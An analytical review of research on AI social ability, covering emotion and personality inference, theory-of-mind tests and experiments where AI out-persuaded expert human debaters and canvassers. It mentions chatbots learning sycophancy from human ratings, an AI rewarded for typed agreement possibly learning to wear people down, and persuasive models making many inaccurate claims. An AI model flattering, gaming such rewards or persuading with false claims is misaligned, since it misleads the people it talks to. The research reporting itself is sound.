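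Another premise is that companies train chatbots on human approval. People rate a chatbot's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Schneider explains that users tend to prefer answers that match what they already think, so chatbots learn to agree with them, a tendency called sycophancy. This probably helps a chatbot to be liked, which may put it in a better position to persuade people later. But it is poor practice for persuasion, which requires changing people's minds.

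Early arrival also seems more likely because human psychology changes slowly. A software company can fix a security flaw overnight, but people have been falling for flattery for thousands of years, so much of what an AI learned about influencing them would keep working. However, people can change their habits much faster than their nature. Many who would once have answered scam emails from supposed foreign princes now delete them unread, and they might also learn to distrust a persuasive AI.

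The argument that social superintelligence would arrive late begins with evolution. For a very long time, people who could win allies and mates tended to leave more descendants, while skill at number theory gave no such advantage. Humans should therefore be much closer to the limit of possible ability in social skills than in mathematics, and harder for an AI to beat. They should also be good at resisting one another's influence.

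This argument is plausible, but it does poorly when applied to language, a closely related ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that humans learn language easily and find abstract logic hard. If evolved abilities were harder for AI to match, AI should have mastered mathematics before prose. Yet in September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots "competent" at short essays and only "emerging" at mathematics. Humans also evolved to deal face to face with people they knew, so evolution may have given them less of an advantage in typed conversations with strangers.

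Practice is another obstacle. A chess program can play millions of games against itself, but an AI practising on people has to wait for them to reply. It could practise on other AIs instead, but what it learned might not work as well on people.

Expense may not be much of a barrier. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 233,000 hours, so paying participants $15 an hour would cost $3.5 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Companies also have records of their users' conversations, some of which end with the user saying they have changed their mind. And many copies of an AI can practise at once and share what they learn, an advantage that *From AGI to ASI* attributes to digital minds in general. The delay matters more for friendship, because a company can't reproduce a ten-year friendship by running many short ones.

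Finally, success with people is hard to verify. A program such as Lean can check a mathematical proof written in its language step by step, which gives an AI reliable feedback to learn from. But someone who types "you've convinced me" may be sincere or may just want the conversation to end, and an AI rewarded for producing those words could learn to wear people down until they typed them. Some kinds of success are easier to verify than others. A shop knows at once whether a customer has bought a sofa, so a late arrival of superhuman ability is more plausible for lasting changes of belief than for sales.

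The events of 2026 don't fully fit either side's view. Among the AI results in mathematics, *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and a proof that solutions to one version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. In the same year, AI models beat elite debaters at changing opinions in typed conversations, which should surprise anyone who expected AI to surpass humans at mathematics long before persuasion.

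Those who expect social superintelligence to arrive late can still reasonably argue that AI's lead may be much larger in mathematics. Human experts had failed for years to reach the mathematical results, while the AI beat the debaters by a few percentage points in one kind of conversation. Neither result covers friendship or persuasion that depends on a shared history.

Altman's forecast has partly held up, since AI beat expert persuaders in one setting before any AI could beat humans in virtually all domains. It is too early to say whether this happened "well before" general superintelligence, which may never arrive.

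The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come largely from fast writing and wide knowledge, which also make it useful for other work. To that extent, better persuasion may come with better general ability, although both sides tend to treat social ability as developing independently of general ability.

### Two imaginary systems

A socially superintelligent AI could be better with people than anyone alive and still know no more science than an ordinary newspaper reader. On its own, it could settle a strike, coax a frightened witness into talking, or raise the money for a cancer laboratory. It could also recruit excellent scientists to work there and stop them from quarrelling.

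An AI with only social superintelligence couldn't check experts' work. If two engineers disagreed about whether a dam would hold, the AI might work out which of them was less sure, but the confident one could be wrong. It couldn't learn a cure for cancer from people who didn't know one. It would also have trouble persuading specialists about their own subject, because they would notice its mistakes, as an oncologist would with claims about cancer.

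The reverse is an AI that is far better at science than any human but hopeless with people. It could prove theorems, design molecules and find flaws in software. It might design a good cancer drug but fail to persuade anxious patients to join the trial. If a health minister kept asking about the cost, it would send more spreadsheets, without realising that the minister was worried about an election. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* predicts that a system with poor social understanding would struggle in complex dealings with people, but notes that researchers still need to test how such weaknesses affect real work.

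Some of a general superintelligence's achievements would need little persuasion to be accepted. Mathematicians would accept a proof that Lean had checked, even if the AI was rude to them. Other achievements would depend more on persuasion, since even an excellent drug needs someone willing to take the first dose.

The first system clearly isn't a general superintelligence. The second is harder to classify, because it depends on how much weakness "virtually all domains" allows. Under the scoring of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose only two points out of 100 for a complete lack of theory of mind. But much human activity involves other people, so an AI that failed at all of it would probably not meet Bostrom's definition.

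An AI that excelled at science but lacked social skill might acquire it by studying people as it studies proteins, if it could get enough data about them. A socially superintelligent AI that was weak at science might persuade human researchers to build it a more capable successor. Social superintelligence would then be a step towards general superintelligence, but only if the researchers were able to build that successor.

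## Reading people

An AI would have to infer people's thoughts and feelings from cues such as words, tone and timing, as humans do.

### Inference from cues

Suppose a friend who usually writes chatty messages answers a question with "Fine." Before the reply came, the probability that she was upset was 0.2. She writes this tersely 60% of the time when she is upset and 10% of the time when she isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

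$$P(\text{upset}\mid\text{terse}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.2}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.12}{0.20} = 0.6$$

The terse reply triples the probability that she is upset to 60%, which still leaves a 40% chance that she isn't. Then she turns down lunch, which she is twice as likely to do when upset. This second cue is easier to add using odds. A probability of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. The refusal doubles them to 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%.

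Doubling the odds is right only if the cues are independent, meaning that for any given mood, a terse reply makes a refusal no more or less likely. A busy day at work could cause both, in which case the refusal is weaker evidence of her mood than it seems.

This mistake is easy to make with text messages. Her reply also has no greeting, emoji, exclamation mark, question in return or kiss at the end. An anxious reader might treat these as five new cues, each twice as likely if she is upset, which would raise the odds from 1.5:1 to 48:1 and make the reader 98% sure that she is. But almost any one-word reply lacks all five, so their absence is almost no evidence that she is upset, and the probability is still about 60%.

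An AI could read a person better than a human does in two ways. It could have more data, such as the person's sleep records and every message they have sent for ten years. Or it could draw better conclusions from the same data, by knowing how often upset people write tersely and noticing which cues overlap. An app with access to a woman's heart rate might guess her mood better than her sister can without being more perceptive. Researchers have to give an AI and people the same cues to find out whether the AI draws better conclusions.

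### Recognising emotion

*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six AI models averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to say whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness.

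Only two of the five tests cover identifying what someone feels, and the models led by 18 percentage points on each. The other three cover choosing how to respond, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting.

The models may have seen some of the questions during training, since all the questions for three of the tests are online. But memorisation probably doesn't explain much of their lead, which was larger on a test of emotion regulation whose questions are under copyright (30 points) than on those three (18 to 26 points).

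A more serious problem is that Alfonso is fictional, so experts or theories of emotion determine the right answers. A high score means that a model agrees with them about how people typically feel. A real Alfonso might be sad because the supervisor, despite his faults, had promised him a promotion. The human scores also came largely from students and online workers. The two best models scored more than two standard deviations above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, about two people in a hundred would do as well.

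The models' lead over humans is much less clear in the Reddit test by Zamani and colleagues (October 2026), which involves real people. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 59% at forecasting how a poster would feel after reading a reply. Three computer science students averaged 60%, and the best of them scored 65%. Guessing would give 25%. Sonnet beat the students' average at forecasting beliefs (83% to 70%) and intentions (80.5% to 72.5%), but the best student scored 85% on both.

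These gaps between the best model and the best student are small. Each student answered 40 questions of each kind, so the gap on beliefs is less than one question and the gap on emotions is two or three. The largest Qwen model was the best at picking the persuasive reply, and it beat the best student by only 76% to 75%. Zamani and colleagues therefore have decent evidence that leading models are about as good at this as a perceptive computer science student, but not that they are as good as the most perceptive people alive.

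Reasoning step by step before answering helped the largest Qwen model read people's emotions but not their beliefs. Its emotion score rose from 41% to 49%, while its belief score fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79%. Zamani and colleagues suggest that careful reasoning helps more with emotions because people tend to hint at them, whereas they state their beliefs openly.

Both tests use only text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nearly all research on empathy in language models does the same, which leaves out the voice, face and body. Leaving out these cues doesn't necessarily favour the AI, since Schlegel and colleagues cite work in which software recognised emotions from video and audio about as accurately as humans do.

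### Inferring personality

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). To test whether an AI can infer these traits, researchers have it score people based on things they have said or written, then compare those scores with the people's own answers to a questionnaire. Researchers usually report the correlation, $r$, which is 0 if the two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 if they line up perfectly.

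In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred personality from people's Facebook updates with an average correlation of $r = 0.29$. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a chatbot interviewed people instead, and the correlations were between 0.38 and 0.58. The chatbot may have done better because it asked follow-up questions when an answer was ambiguous, though the two experiments also differed in other ways.

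Participants in the chatbot experiment rated the chatbot's profile of them as accurate as the questionnaire's, at about 4 out of 5, even though the two profiles had significantly different scores for agreeableness and extraversion.

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial models score people's personalities from transcripts of daily video diaries and of recordings in which people said whatever was on their minds. The average of the models' scores agreed best with people's ratings of themselves. That agreement matched or exceeded several established benchmarks, including how closely other people's ratings usually match a person's own.

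The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* says that the AI often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family did, but later says that the study did not compare the AI's judgements with theirs. The first statement presumably relies on figures from earlier studies. A direct comparison would need friends and AI to judge the same people, and the friends would have years of extra information about them.

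Better inference can make a large difference without any extra data about the person. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used 518 interview transcripts, averaging about 3,000 words. GPT-5 mini did poorly when simply asked to score personality from them. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and the interviewees' questionnaire scores, and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, it reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, though openness remained hard to infer.

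The model was trained on other people's interviews, but it had no more information about the person it was assessing than GPT-5 mini did. The interviews came from five studies of groups such as firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, so some of the model's accuracy may have come from recognising a person's group and predicting the group's average.

All these correlations measure agreement with people's descriptions of themselves, which may be wrong. If a man thinks he is easy-going but his colleagues dread working with him, an AI that agrees with the colleagues will score lower. An AI could therefore become better at judging people's personalities than they are themselves, yet score worse. It is fairer to check the AI's personality ratings against what people go on to do, and Wright and colleagues found that these ratings did help to predict daily behaviour and mental health.

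### Predicting behaviour

Predicting what a group will do on average is much easier than predicting what one of its members will do. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, found that AI forecasts of the average effects in economics studies were substantially better than assuming no effect or using the average from other papers. But a forecaster can predict average effects well without understanding any particular participant, just as an insurer can predict how many drivers will crash without knowing which ones.

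An AI's knowledge is uneven even for this kind of prediction. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures that knowledge by "equivalent sample size", the number of people whose records a conventional statistical model would need to predict something, such as income, as accurately as a language model does. Using data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, Gao and colleagues found that language models had a lot of useful information about some economic variables and much less about others.

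To predict individuals, researchers build "digital twins", language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would, based on detailed information about that person. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), this information made the predictions significantly better, but the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Without personal information, the correlation was only 0.08.

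An earlier study of digital twins reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions, one person at a time. Nearly everyone likes holidays more than tax audits, so a twin that predicted only this shared preference would do well on that measure. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* compared answers across people, one question at a time. This is the measure that matters for reading people, because it tests whether the twins can tell one person from another.

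Digital twins of people in well-documented jobs may do better. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model played the chief financial officer of a particular company and predicted how optimistic that person would be in a quarterly survey. Its predictions correlated with the real answers even after the researchers accounted for what the person had said the quarter before, so it wasn't just repeating old answers. Its accuracy depended on how much information it had.

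Humans aren't very good at this either, so matching them is a low bar. In *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), language models predicted how people would respond to a programme for changing health behaviour about as well as human raters did. Both sets of predictions differed from how people actually responded, and some raters said they would have needed to know more about them.

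An AI can also make the right prediction for the wrong reason. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models could make choices similar to people's while responding to different features of the options. This may not matter in familiar situations, but a model that predicts a shopper's choices from the wrong features could fail when the shop changes its prices.

### Tracking beliefs and the trouble with testing it

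People's beliefs can change several times in a conversation, so reading someone well requires tracking those changes. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked them to rate their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. About half the participants barely changed their ratings. The rest changed theirs a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back.

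The researchers also tested whether AI could imitate these changes. Another AI rated how human each conversation partner seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and a language model playing a person scored 65. A system that kept a record of the person's related beliefs, and made Bayesian updates to it after each message, scored 81. This suggests that language models don't track a changing mind well on their own, and that a separate record can help. But it is weak evidence about how well AI reads people, because acting like a plausible person is easier than following a specific one, and the judge was an AI.

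Most tests of theory of mind are much simpler. They describe a scene like the one with Sally's marble and ask what a character believes or will do. Language models can pass written versions of the Sally task, but researchers found that small changes to the story could make them fail. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) explains that these failures led researchers to suspect that high scores came from shortcuts. For example, a model could get the Sally task right by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without representing anyone's beliefs.

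Some psychologists are frustrated with these tests. At a 2026 workshop on theory of mind in AI, Geoff Bird of the University of Oxford called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests and benchmarks (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026, *ToM4AI 2026*).

Harder stories would solve only part of the problem, because the test-taker would still be observing people rather than interacting with them. In ordinary life, people have to find out what someone thinks by talking to them, and then decide what to say. Someone who wants a friend to go vegan would benefit from first finding out whether the friend cares more about animals, the climate or quick dinners. Researchers call this ability "planning theory of mind". It means understanding how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, and using that understanding during an interaction to plan how to change those beliefs and desires.

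### The three-proposal game

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to test planning theory of mind. A persuader has to get a target to choose one of three proposals, A, B or C. Each proposal affects three things, which in one scenario are the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target is missing four.

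The persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target starts out preferring C and would choose B if it learned all nine facts. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't hear too much about B. In one example, the persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development, which the target likes, and that C makes AI less safe. If the persuader adds that B increases both speed and public trust, the target picks B.

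In the "revealed" condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, but in the "hidden" condition the persuader has to ask.

The target in the first experiment was a "rational bot". It answered questions truthfully, believed what it was told and chose the proposal that best fitted its fixed values. It never volunteered information, and flattery or rhetoric had no effect on it. The only way to persuade it was to share facts that favoured the desired proposal and withhold facts that counted against it.

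A persuader could occasionally win by luck. Of the nine facts, two are needed, two are harmful and five make no difference. If a persuader reveals $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is:

$$\frac{7^n - 2 \times 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

The denominator counts every sequence of $n$ facts. Of these, $7^n$ contain neither harmful fact. Subtracting $6^n$ twice removes the sequences that lack one of the needed facts or the other, and adding $5^n$ corrects for those that lack both, which were subtracted twice. The result peaks at 7.5%, when $n$ is 6. Moore and colleagues used a slightly stricter standard of 10% for the first experiment and 7.5% after that.

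The researchers compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with people recruited online. In the second experiment, human targets replaced the bot and played a role with assigned values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated with a survey. The table gives the share of games each persuader won.

| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
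|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% |

o3 did no better than chance against the bot when it had to discover what the bot knew and wanted. Saying too much loses the game, and o3 revealed facts before it had found out enough. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while the human persuaders revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions.

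When o3 started with the same information, it won almost three times as often as the humans, who did no better with the information than without it. Their main difficulty was probably working out which facts to reveal, which o3 did very well.

With human targets, o3 led in every comparison, but only its leads in the revealed condition were statistically significant. The samples were also small, and the 94% represents 17 wins in 18 games. The researchers excluded more than half the games in each of these two experiments, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the values the target was supposed to have.

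The model, o3, beat human persuaders without reading their targets better. It mostly persuaded people in ways that didn't depend on finding the right facts for them. In the hidden role-playing games, it asked only 0.4 questions per game, although people volunteered some information, which made questions less necessary. Moore and colleagues also calculated that o3 would have won only 2% of those games if the rational bot had heard the same facts and made the choice.

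In a question-and-answer test, as in the revealed condition, the model gets the relevant information and has to draw a conclusion from it. The results for o3 show that a model can be excellent at this but hopeless at getting the information for itself. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that an AI could work out what a guarded stranger wants, and so is success at persuasion.

Moore and colleagues argue that o3 relies on associations between situations and behaviour, while humans understand mental states as causes, but their experiments don't establish this. They acknowledge that o3 might also have failed because it was bad at planning several steps ahead, or because it was used to more cooperative conversation partners than the bot.

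### Newer models

Much stronger models have come out since o3, so we shouldn't take its 6% as the limit of what AI can do. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026), Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested some later models, including GPT-5, on a different kind of planning, in which the model has to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects around. For example, to make Sally believe that the marble is in the basket when it is really in the box, the model could let her see it in the basket, send her out of the room and then move it to the box.

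GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, 40 people recruited online who had passed two easy versions of the task. The setting affected GPT-5 more than it did the humans. On tasks involving false beliefs, GPT-5's success rate typically varied by about 4 percentage points between settings such as a hospital and a wedding, compared with about 2 points for the humans.

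Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions, to check whether a model that answered them correctly could also do the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the questions correctly for 355 of the 440 false-belief tasks, but completed only 183 of those 355. GPT-5 completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it had got wrong, so its answers barely predicted which tasks it would fail.

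This is real progress in planning around other people's beliefs, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 would pass the test that o3 failed. The characters in these tasks go wherever the model sends them and have no wishes of their own, so the model never has to work out what anyone wants. The tasks are closer to Moore and colleagues' revealed condition, where o3 already did better than people.

### What superhuman reading would require

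These experiments compared AI with students, online workers and people who had taken a test years earlier, not with people who are exceptionally good at reading others. In the three-proposal game, a minority of the human persuaders won every game they played, so an AI that beat the human average of 29% could still be far behind the best humans.

A better test would have the AI and a group of people who are outstanding at reading others, such as hostage negotiators and experienced therapists, each interview the same strangers for half an hour. Each would then predict what the strangers would do over the next few months and give a probability for each prediction. The AI would need to be clearly more accurate than the best human. Its confidence would also have to match how often it was right, since anyone who is 98% confident about the meaning of a one-word message will sometimes be badly wrong.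 Some of the strangers should have something to hide, because reading people is most useful when they don't volunteer what they think.

Even a perfect reader would make mistakes. If the only cue is whether the friend's reply is terse, the best strategy is to guess that she is upset only when it is terse. This is right 84% of the time. Always guessing that she isn't upset is right 80% of the time, so an AI with flawless inference would beat someone who ignored her messages by only four percentage points.

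More cues would raise the limit on accuracy, but not to 100%. If a woman hasn't decided whether to take a job, there is no decision to read yet, and her choice may depend on a phone call she gets tomorrow. People also mispredict their own behavior, so even a complete record of someone's intentions wouldn't perfectly predict what they do.

With emotions, people also disagree about the right answer. Zamani and colleagues showed their three students the Reddit posters' real replies and asked them to pick the emotion from four options. Any two students agreed only 70 to 75% of the time. The official answers came from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so another model that scored 95% might be better at agreeing with Gemini than at recognising what the posters felt.

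## Persuading people

Persuasion is easier to score than mood because researchers don't have to decide what a person really felt. They ask people for an opinion, have someone argue with them, and then ask again.

### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose a man rates his agreement with building more nuclear power stations at 40 out of 100, argues with an AI for a quarter of an hour, and then gives a rating of 55. The conversation may not explain all 15 points. He may have thought harder about nuclear power because someone had asked him about it, or he may just have picked a different number the second time. Researchers therefore assign some people at random to a control group, which has no persuasive conversation, and subtract that group's change:

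$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{persuaded}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

If ratings rise by an average of 12 points among people who talked to the persuader and by 2 points in the control group, the effect is 10 percentage points. Researchers usually estimate this effect by comparing the groups' final ratings and adjusting for their starting ones, which is slightly more precise than subtracting one average change from the other.

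An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved. The figure also depends on what people choose to report. Someone who has spent fifteen minutes with a persistent partner may claim to agree more out of politeness, a pressure that a control group chatting about gardening doesn't face. Researchers can check for this by asking again months later, or by seeing whether people will give money.

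### What makes an AI persuasive

The largest experiment of this kind had no human persuaders. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person to measure how much each affected persuasion.

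Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but size mattered less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the study would predict from a hundredfold increase. The difference came from post-training, the further training a company gives a model after it has learned from a huge body of text.

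The researchers also tried post-training models to persuade. Having models imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. A second method worked better. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, picked one. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, Meta's downloadable model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Some models of that size can run on a laptop, so a company can't keep persuasive AI away from fraudsters just by guarding its best model. The method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter much.

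Giving the AI personal information added 0.4 points on average, and no version of personalisation added more than 1. Some of the models received the person's age, party and ideology, along with the reasons the person had given for their opinion. These small gains are evidence against the view that AI will persuade by finding each person's weak spot. They are weaker evidence about what knowing someone well could do, because a sister knows far more about a person than a profile like this contains. The models without a profile could also still respond to whatever people told them during the conversation.

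The researchers also gave the models different persuasion strategies. Providing a lot of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, did worse than that plain instruction. So did moral reframing, which ties a policy to values the other person already holds.

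This fits the study's main finding, that messages denser in information were more persuasive. Each extra claim that someone could check, such as a statistic about hospital waiting times, went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of these claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the AI, and 75% among models that companies had post-trained themselves.

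The more persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But for the newer GPT-4o, the share rated accurate dropped from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to focus on information. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

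False claims don't seem to have made these versions persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but didn't become more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and then use weaker material.

### AI against expert persuaders

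In the 2026 contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models the information strategy that had worked best in the Levers study. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion in 18,978 conversations. Three measured opinions on ten British policy questions. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political.

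Every group of human persuaders except the random online workers had a financial incentive to try hard, with the best four in each group sharing prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners had come through four rounds against more than 1,000 other online workers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

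| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | More research, plus two 4-hour coaching sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

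The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Some people may be much more persuasive than the average, so the researchers estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, which is sensible when someone has held only a dozen conversations but could make an exceptional persuader look ordinary. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. Chance alone would produce about 16, so there is no good evidence that any of these people was more persuasive than the AI.

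The humans were no more persuasive when they used a warmer style, relying mainly on stories, the other person's values or careful listening, than when they relied on facts. They said they had used the warmer style in 71% of their conversations, and the AI's lead in those was 6.0 points.

The debaters then had eight hours to learn from the AI. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but they shifted people's views by only 1.0 point more than before, which could easily be chance. The gap between them and the AI in the same experiments shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

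### Holding the AI to human speed

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a slowed-down AI, which waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. Its effect was within about 1.7 points of the coached debaters'.

The slowed-down AI still had a small advantage in how much it wrote. Its conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and they wrote about 280.

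The researchers think the full-speed AI won because it could fit more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed-down version. Slowing it down also lowered people's ratings, most of all for how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, and less for how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

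This is good evidence that volume matters, but the number of claims can't be the only factor. Judging by the increase the researchers report, the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made 12. When the researchers included the slowed-down AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The limit changed both the length of the messages and the wait between them, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed from those of quantity.

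It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A fast stream of arguments also leaves people less time to think of objections.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people felt they had learned just as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. This is worrying because it means that being careless with the truth doesn't make a persuader less effective, at least within a single conversation.

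### Asking for money

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023.

The AI raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus (about 21p per person) compared with a control conversation, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6% (about 7p). Most of the AI's lead came from larger donations, though it also persuaded more people to donate.

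Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because earlier research had found that this kind of information moves people to act. They didn't test a slowed-down AI in this experiment, so it's unclear whether fast writing explains the result. People rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive techniques they were asked about, and also found it more empathetic. But people who have just given away their bonus may rate everything about the conversation favorably, so these ratings are weak evidence about which techniques worked.

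### What remained months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back. In the three experiments on opinions, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

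The AI was still ahead, but only by 1.5 points. A slightly larger share of its effect also remained, 14% compared with 5% for the humans. That difference is too uncertain to draw conclusions from, because the remaining human effect could have been as high as 1.9 points, about a quarter of its initial size.

Even less of the effect persisted in the money experiment. About four and a half months later, people received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision.

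Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to attribute to inattention, or to people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. That seems right about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared. Some people probably changed their minds and then drifted back as they met other arguments or forgot the ones they had heard, while others may never have changed their minds. The researchers also hadn't planned this follow-up when they registered the original experiments, although they analysed it the same way.

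In the Levers study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after one month. Together, the two studies suggest that most of the persuasion fades within months, though they used different models and issues.

How much this matters depends on what the persuader wants. A charity keeps the 21p even if the donor would refuse next time, and a campaign that talks to voters a few days before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote. Someone trying to change public opinion on immigration would need to keep talking to people. None of these experiments tested whether a second or tenth conversation on the same issue adds to the effect of the first, and that might matter more than the size of the AI's lead in a single conversation.

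### Superhuman persuasion or superhuman typing?

Kobi Hackenburg, who led both studies, previewed the contest with experts in a March 2026 lecture, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (Hackenburg, 2026). The lecture's full title includes the phrase "superhuman persuasion". A sceptic could reply that the AI is superhuman only at typing and remembering facts.

The sceptic's best evidence is that the AI lost its lead when it had to write like a human. The experiment's rules also made it hard for human persuaders to keep up. They couldn't paste in text, which stopped them from using AI but also from using their own notes, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A debater with a folder of prepared paragraphs might have sent 300 words in a few seconds. The AI also showed little sign of understanding individuals especially well. Personal information hardly helped it in the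 Levers study, and o3 beat human persuaders in the three-proposal game without working out what its targets knew.

On the other hand, knowing a great deal and producing it at the right moment is a large part of being persuasive. We count a barrister's mastery of the documents in a case as part of their skill. The AI's success wasn't just a matter of length either, since the number of claims it made predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and it had to find claims relevant to what the other person had just said. Even at human speed, it matched some of the best debaters in the world after they had researched the issues and spent eight hours studying how it worked.

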